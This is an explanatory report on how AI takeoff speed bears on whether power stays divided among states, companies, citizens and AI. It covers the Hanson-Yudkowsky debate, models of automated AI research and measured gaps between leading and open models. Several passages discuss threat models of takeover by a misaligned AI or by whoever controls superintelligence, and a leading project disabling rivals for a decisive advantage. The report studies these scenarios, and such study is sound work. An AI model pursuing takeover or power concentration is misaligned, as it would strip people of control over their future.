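# Takeoff speed and the survival of a multipolar world after transformative AI

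## What would it mean for divided power to survive transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society is at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. One of the oldest disputes about it is about who would hold power afterwards. At present nobody can overrule everyone else. There are around two hundred separate states, several companies compete to develop the most capable AI, and in many countries courts, elections and private property limit what rulers can do. Some writers expect transformative AI to put one actor above all the rest, whether a company, a state, a small group of people or an AI system, while others expect power to stay divided. Much of the argument depends on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it.

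Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that forecasters often turn this into something measurable, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Karnofsky's definition refers to AI's effects, which can come long after the abilities that produce them. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; it spreads into products and workplaces; and productivity, jobs or national security measurably change. In American manufacturing, two to four decades passed between the first adoption of electricity and sector-wide gains in productivity. AI products can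 spread much faster, as ChatGPT did when it reached 100 million users within two months. A long gap between abilities and effects could matter a good deal for the division of power, because a developer might gain an advantage over its rivals, or over its own government, while the economy still looked ordinary.

### Measuring takeoff

CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, distinguishes timelines, or how long it will be until advanced AI arrives, from takeoff speed, the pace of change after it arrives. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later, or human-level AI next year and thirty years of gradual improvement after that.

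The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, takeoff begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has present-day information and tools, and it ends when a machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarises his categories as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Over decades, governments could negotiate treaties and build new institutions. Over months, they could at best use the institutions they already had, and over hours they could rely only on preparations already in place.

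In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead uses an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%, so even a slow takeoff by this test would be faster than any growth in the history of the world economy. Christiano watched output because he considered faster growth a good barometer for AI's other effects, including large military advantages, according to a quotation in a comment on *Heretical Thoughts on AI*.

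Bostrom's and Christiano's measures of takeoff speed can disagree. Suppose a laboratory takes its AI from human level to superintelligence in eighteen months without releasing it, while world output keeps growing at 3%, and output then doubles within a year of release. That takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's measure and fast by Christiano's. If weaker AI instead first doubles world output over four years, and AI then goes from human level to superintelligence in a weekend, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's measure and fast by Bostrom's. Sarma and colleagues note that the measures can diverge if AI improves rapidly inside laboratories before anyone deploys it. That case matters most for power, because rivals and regulators who watch growth statistics would see no sign of this progress until late.

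Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI falls short of people but already has a huge impact, to when it reaches human level. Davidson chose this period because he thinks people disagree more about it. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the report, he expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Some people had called this a slow takeoff. What a "slow" takeoff implies about who ends up most powerful therefore depends on which period the speaker is timing.

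### One power or several

A world is multipolar when several actors hold power and none can overrule the rest, and unipolar when one actor can. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination.

That is a high bar. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not come to rule the world. People disagree about whether it could have. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book led by Katja Grace (2014), one participant thought that an early and unrestrained attack on Soviet cities might have brought domination. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

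An actor with a decisive advantage might also decline to use it, or use it while leaving others considerable freedom. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, and allows that this agency could be a tyranny, an AI or a democracy. A worldwide democracy would be unipolar at the level of states, but its citizens could still dismiss their rulers. To ask whether power stays divided, we therefore also have to specify who it is divided between.

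### Four divisions of power

Power stays divided between states if several governments can refuse the strongest one's demands and expect to survive. They might do this with their own AI, nuclear deterrence, alliances, or control over something the strongest government needs.

Power stays divided between AI companies if customers, employees and governments can turn from the leading developer to a rival of comparable ability. This division could end while the balance between states held. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff, which could leave one national project in each of several countries. A single company might also defeat all its competitors and still obey courts and regulators.

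Power is divided between rulers and citizens because rulers need many other people as voters, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. With AI soldiers and officials, a handful of people in each of two superpowers could govern without anyone else's consent, even while the two countries held each other in check for a century. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

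Finally, power can be divided between humans and AI systems, and this division holds as long as people keep real power over what happens to them. A misaligned AI, one that pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, could end it by force. Gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step replacement of people by AI, could end it without anyone seizing power. Having many powers does not protect against either outcome. CeSIA describes a takeoff as multipolar when several AI systems or organisations advance in parallel with comparable abilities, and a dozen AI systems that kept one another in balance would meet that description even if humans decided nothing.

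People now share power through states, courts, markets, elections and property. All of these could persist in name only, much as the Roman Senate went on meeting for centuries under the emperors. To survive meaningfully, they have to keep constraining the powerful. A state survives if its government can take decisions that more powerful outsiders dislike. Courts survive if the party with the best AI sometimes loses a case and complies, and elections survive if they can remove the people who command the army and the data centres. Property requires that owners can refuse to sell, and markets require that buyers can go elsewhere. Institutions can change and still meet these conditions. Industrialisation, for example, changed who held power in most of the countries it reached but left power divided.

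### How speed came to imply a single winner

A common view is that a fast takeoff leaves one winner, while a slow takeoff leaves many powers. The idea took shape in a blog debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Hanson opened with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the main results to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team didn't displace any competitors. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of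 small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what would be new about an AI that could rewrite its own design. Human inventors have improved their tools and methods, but their brains have stayed much the same. Such an AI would be improving the inventor itself, and each gain would help it make the next. Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

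Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about more than speed. Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor outruns the others, including leaks of information, dependence on suppliers, and whether a design rests on a few crucial choices or many small ones. He did not include the pace of progress. Yudkowsky accepted the factors and brought speed into the argument by adding "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term. Hanson doubts that there will be a *local* explosion. In a passage from his later book *The Age of Em*, reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, such an explosion starts with one AI system and a small team whose resources are tiny on a global scale. But he does expect rapid growth. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*,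 part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, describes him as expecting an economy that doubles every few weeks or months, with AI capability spread among many systems. So one of the two people who began the debate already expected very fast change in a world with many powers.

Hanson and Yudkowsky may also have been talking partly about different periods. A reader of Yudkowsky's post *Singletons Rule OK* suggested that Hanson was describing the period after the first computer emulations of human brains, and Yudkowsky the period after an intelligence explosion. Both could be right if a long time separated the two.

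Bostrom's book explicitly linked takeoff speed to divided power by comparing how long takeoff lasts with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. He judged from twentieth-century technology races that leads of a few months to a few years were typical. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader almost certainly finishes before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects probably go through it together. Either outcome is possible if it lasts months or years.

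Bostrom also saw that overlapping takeoffs do not guarantee a balance of power. In one of his examples, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. The leader's AI takes nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. The rival's AI is then still three months away from the first of those points, so the leader could disable its rival even without a fast takeoff.

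Christiano, commenting in Grace's discussion, agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant disputed that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everybody else, because it might only need to outmatch a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies. Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold rise would give the team only a modest fraction of world output (about $10 trillion of roughly $80 trillion at the time), and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

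By 2018, "fast takeoff" had begun to refer to the number of winners as well as to speed. The abstract of Christiano's essay uses it to mean a breakthrough within a small group, and contrasts it with a continuous and distributed acceleration. On that usage, a fast takeoff favours a small group by definition. The claim that a fast takeoff concentrates power and a slow one spreads it can be tested only if speed and the distribution of power are defined separately, and both halves of it are then open to dispute. Writing for AI Impacts in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrased the argument for the slow half as he had often heard it. On that argument, one project can hardly produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, so growth will resemble the industrial revolution, shared through trade and stolen technology, and coalitions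 will balance against whoever is in front. Kokotajlo replied that a soft takeoff can still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* raises an objection to the fast half, which is that if progress accelerates uniformly, even an intelligence explosion gives no project the chance to pull ahead.

How much of the common view holds depends on four premises. The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in ability that a given lead in time produces. A ceiling, a level beyond which AI stops improving or further improvement adds little power, would let followers catch up or at least hold out. Power concentrates to the extent that computing hardware, money, secrets and political office gather in a few hands faster than sale, copying, theft and law disperse them. And the harder AI is to align, the more likely it is that an AI system no human controls will win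 a race.

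## How fast could AI improve once it does the research?

The main reason to expect AI to improve fast is that AI could do AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Economists and AI researchers have since turned Good's argument into a model with quantities they can try to measure. In that model, progress accelerates only if each improvement adds research capacity faster than further improvements become harder to find.

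### The software feedback loop

AI developers use computing hardware, or compute, to train new models, run experiments and run finished models. Once a model can do a researcher's job, a developer can use its chips to run a staff of AI researchers. If they find a way to get the same work out of the model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can then look for the next improvement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this software loop because a developer can put a better model to work almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. If the loop sharply accelerates progress without additional hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

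Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, but a single company could have enough compute to run millions of AI researchers. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, and they assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models.

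Other technologies have also helped improve themselves. Engineers have designed computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips, for example. But people have done most of the design work, so a faster chip sped up only part of the job. As AI takes over more research tasks, each software improvement speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

### The growth model

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computation. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe research in general:

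dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the rate at which software improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they are only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work and get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, a staff of fixed size improves software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same staff adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

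With a fixed human staff and any β above zero, percentage growth therefore slows down. Full automation changes this because the staff grows as the software improves. If a developer devotes a fixed amount of compute, C, to running AI researchers, then L = CA, since doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers that the chips can run. Putting CA in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

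Both δ and C are constant, so we can write k for δC^λ and p for the exponent on A:

dA/dt = kA^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

Better software adds researchers, which raises p through λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers p through β. If p is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the model reaches a vertical asymptote, a date at which A becomes infinite. For example, if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. The equation might still describe a long stretch of growth before some limit slows it.

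Many writers use a different number, r, the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues define as λ/β. When growth is steady, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research labour. Since λ − β = β(r − 1), p = 1 + β(r − 1), so p rises above 1 exactly when r does. Their values can still differ, and if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, r is 2 and p is 1.4. Ord uses the letter r for the exponent that this report calls p. The "return to research" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) is λ/β, the same as Chan and colleagues' r.

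### From r to a speed

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who in 2025 used historical data to estimate r for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, so progress would accelerate after full automation. But the 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would gradually fade.

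Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r and p are both about 1.39. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent software progress, so the second would take about 3.4 months and the third about 2.6. After eight or nine doublings, or about a year and a half, software would be improving ten times as fast as at the start.

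The calculation measures time from full automation and assumes that nothing else slows progress. It also requires software to become more than 350 times as efficient before the pace of progress rises tenfold.

A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, whereas Ord's version of the model assumes that λ is at most 1. If we set λ to 1 and keep r at 1.39, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17, and efficiency has to rise nearly 4,000-fold. The result is far more sensitive to r. With λ at 1 and r at 1.1, the same acceleration would take about five and a half years and require a hundred-billion-fold rise in efficiency, so software would probably reach some limit first. An r slightly above 1 is therefore a much weaker reason to expect an explosion than an r of 1.4.

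Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r could be too high or too low. They come from a period in which compute grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more hardware, which would make r too high. They also leave out most improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the authors who published in each subfield, which is only a rough guide to how much work people did.

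### What could slow the loop

The model already includes diminishing returns, through β. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required more and more researchers. An r above 1 means the AI workforce would grow fast enough to offset the diminishing returns.

One experiment suggests that AI agents can run out of good ideas sooner than people do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% gain in speed. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem. The agents were better value than people only on small budgets, and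 the break-even point ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

The evidence on **compute** is more divided. Researchers find better software by running experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took up about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If ideas have to be tested at close to the scale of the largest models, millions of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. More efficient software would not remove this bottleneck, because the largest training runs would become more ambitious in the same proportion as experiments came to need less compute. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software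 intelligence explosion would then be impossible. If small experiments reliably predict what works at large scale, however, compute would limit progress much less. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but not in all. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is plentiful but relatively small ones when it is scarce.

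People who closely study the AI companies disagree about how much more productive researchers must become for AI research as a whole to go twice as fast. A researcher writing for METR (2026) guesses about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around five. Anthropic's staff had reported a roughly fourfold gain from its Mythos model, and the company thought that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger. On all three estimates, higher researcher productivity alone increases the pace of progress much less than proportionally.

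Data could become scarce too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models increasingly learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. AI research partly suits this method, since an agent can change software and measure the result. Biology suits it less, because experiments are slower and more expensive.

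The third friction is **hard-to-automate tasks**. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive stages, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that stage free, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues describe the likely result as a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI works on the easier part, then stalls unless AI also learns to improve the rest. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks. Nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

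Choosing what to work on could be one bottleneck. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical. Models show signs of improving at research decisions too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports tests of these decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.

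Finally, some **slow processes** take time however many researchers there are. A training run for a leading model can last three months or more. Developers can make training more efficient, or keep improving a model after its initial training, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these methods could help. With a tenfold acceleration, software efficiency would double about every two weeks, or more than six times during a three-month training run. To sustain that pace, developers would have to make each new model about a hundred times as efficient as the last, or achieve most of the progress without full training runs.

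### Why generation time matters

The equation dA/dt = kA^p leaves out such delays and assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. Ord calls the time AI needs to improve its successor the generation time. He replaces the smooth equation with a model that moves in steps, each with its own length.

In one of Ord's examples, A increases by A² in every round. Suppose A starts at 1 and every round takes three months. A then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over the first year, and passes three million three months later. This is faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The smooth version of the same rule, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after three months, when A in the stepped version has only doubled.

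Ord shows that the same holds for any fixed generation time, and whenever generation times cannot fall below some minimum, however short. A vertical asymptote requires them to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. For example, rounds lasting a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, add up to one year. Shrinking towards zero is not enough on its own, since the total length of rounds lasting a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, grows without limit. If generation times do shrink fast enough, adding just 1 to A in every round produces a vertical asymptote.

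The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion of this kind in 1985. If AI takes two years to double the speed of computers, it then runs twice as fast and needs one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. Ord considers it highly unlikely that the time between AI generations could keep shrinking this way. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades to design, and a better method of initial training could take months. An AI agent might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those rewrites would probably soon stop helping unless the underlying model also changed.

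Very fast growth is still possible. Ord thinks an explosion might begin with accelerating growth, as AI replaces human labour and generation times fall. Once generation times reached their minimum, growth could settle at a constant but much higher rate, provided that each round still multiplied A by about the same factor. It would slow later as A approached a ceiling. Even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would produce a decade of progress each year. It would also widen the gap in capability between a leading developer and a rival a few months behind.

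Ord's argument also limits what we can learn from estimates of r. Whether growth is heading for an asymptote depends on the feedback loop's whole course, but we estimate r from a short stretch of history. If an AI system's measured intelligence grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be accelerating, but the same pattern could continue forever without reaching an asymptote.

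### How much of the research AI already does

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025, and their views differed partly by where they worked. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea of AI recursively improving itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

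Company researchers have seen the recent progress firsthand, which is a reason to take their views seriously. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a financial interest in high expectations. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited agreed to take part, and Field and colleagues found some of them through personal contacts, so the proportions may not hold for AI researchers in general.

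The companies have since published their own measurements. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research and development work that AI did largely on its own, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of code is a weaker indicator, because AI may write longer programs than people would for the same purpose, or programs that people wouldn't have thought worth writing.

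OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research.

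METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. It doubled roughly every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the recent trend continued, by mid-2028 AI would be able to do tasks that take a human expert several months. Anthropic reports that METR found Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR's existing tasks could measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam argues that the length of real tasks that agents could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's data implied. Ord adds that even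 an infinite time horizon would show only that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task tested, and that the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn quickly.

None of these figures directly shows whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. The best evidence comes from an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's index of benchmark scores (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess, which it considered very uncertain, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of the help came from AI assisting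 human researchers, but there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The speedup estimate had been about 1.7 before METR included Anthropic's unreleased models, so outsiders who see only public models could miss some of the change.

The index may exaggerate the improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also have to take much of the finding on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* describes some disagreement within METR's team. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research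 but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

Even a doubling of speed does not show that progress could keep accelerating without more people or compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to making that possible, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. They assume that doubling research inputs roughly doubles software efficiency (r is about 1), because software efficiency, research staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled every year. For progress to keep accelerating under that assumption, those 4.5 points must at least double the amount of effective research, which is an increase of about 15%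 per point.

So far the gain seems to have been smaller than this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff later reported, each point has added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably an overestimate, in which case each point has added less. But the threshold depends heavily on r. It would be about 13% per point if r is 1.2, the lowest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and about 8% if r is 1.9, the highest. The latter is slightly less than the gain implied by the staff survey. The gain per point has probably been rising, so the average since early 2025 may understate how much the newest models contribute.

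## Would the leading developer pull away from its rivals?

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff to have one winner is that it would turn a short lead in time into a large capability gap, meaning the leader's AI could do much more than a rival's at a given moment. But the gap widens this way only if followers stay about as many months behind as before.

### How four months becomes a capability gap

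Suppose a follower always has the software that the leader had four months earlier. If software efficiency grows exponentially, the ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's stays constant. With a doubling every 4.5 months, the starting pace that Chan and colleagues assume, that ratio is about 1.9, so the follower would need about 1.9 times as many chips as the leader to run the same number of AI researchers.

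When growth accelerates, the ratio rises. If p is above 1, the equation dA/dt = kA^p has an asymptote, and a leader with τ months left before reaching it has an A proportional to τ^(−1/(p−1)). The follower has τ + 4 months left. Dividing one by the other gives:

leader's A / follower's A = ((τ + 4) / τ)^(1/(p−1))

If p is 2, the outer exponent is 1, and the leader's software is 16/12, or about 1.3, times as efficient as the follower's a year before the asymptote. It is 5 times as efficient a month before and 17 times as efficient a quarter of a month before. The table adds two smaller values of p, including 1.39, which comes from averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.

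| Time left before the leader's asymptote | p = 2 | p = 1.5 | p = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| One month | 5 | 25 | 62 |
| A quarter of a month | 17 | 289 | about 1,400 |

A smaller p gives a larger ratio here because the table measures time back from the asymptote. At time τ before the asymptote, efficiency grows at a rate of 1/((p−1)τ), which is twice as fast for p = 1.5 as for p = 2. If two curves started today at the same growth rate, the one with the larger p would reach its asymptote sooner and would soon have the wider gap.

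The asymptote is a property of the equation, and no developer will reach infinite efficiency. But the gap can widen without an asymptote. In Ord's stepped example, where A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over a year, the leader's A would be 2, 3, 7 and then 43 times that of a follower one three-month round behind. Even steady exponential growth produces a wide gap if it is fast enough. After a tenfold acceleration, with efficiency doubling about every two weeks, a four-month lead would make the leader more than 400 times as efficient as the follower. If p is below 1, however, the ratio falls towards 1 as progress slows.

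### Why a lead might shrink

All these figures assume that the follower stays exactly four months behind. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument that a slow takeoff can still give one project a decisive strategic advantage relied on a similar assumption. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else during or after the industrial revolution could probably have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should give the same advantage, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology today.

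No country kept a thirty-year lead during the industrial revolution. Britain tried to stop its machine designs from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled them out. Kokotajlo thought a single AI company would find secrecy easier, because it would have far fewer people to watch and would need to keep its secrets for a few years at most. He saw at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world, even in Christiano's kind of future.

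Kokotajlo later withdrew the step about keeping the lead, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Developers would behave like this if each kept all its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo compares public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its stock of secret ideas grows slightly, but its rivals get through the same number of ideas much faster. If the stock stayed the same while everyone's progress sped up tenfold, a three-year lead would shrink to under four months.

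The four-month example therefore describes one extreme, in which developers share nothing, the lead stays fixed and the gap widens. At the other extreme, nearly all research is public, the gap in ideas hardly changes and the lead shrinks. Kokotajlo still believes a lead of a few months to three years would be enough for a decisive advantage. He also thinks a company could probably get one if it did about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. One reader suggested that leaks and spying might speed up less than technology does, which would help the leader. Kokotajlo agreed but was unsure whether this would outweigh the tendency of leads to shrink.

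### How far behind the followers are

The most thoroughly measured gap is between closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, measured this gap for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the highest-scoring open model so far and found the most recent date on which the best available model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. On average, open models were four months behind, compared with three months in an earlier estimate covering January 2023 to October 2025.

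The 5% test is lenient toward open models. When Epoch required an open model's central score to be higher than the closed model's, the delay rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. If doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, an 8-point gap corresponds to roughly a 3.4-fold difference in efficiency. Epoch thinks its figures may understate the true gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

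Later estimates of the gap mostly fall between three and seven months. On 3 December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese open model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

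The delay also depends on the task. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2's hacking abilities. The model matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but was nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so open models seemed to be catching up. By October, however, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was still 6 to 7 months behind.

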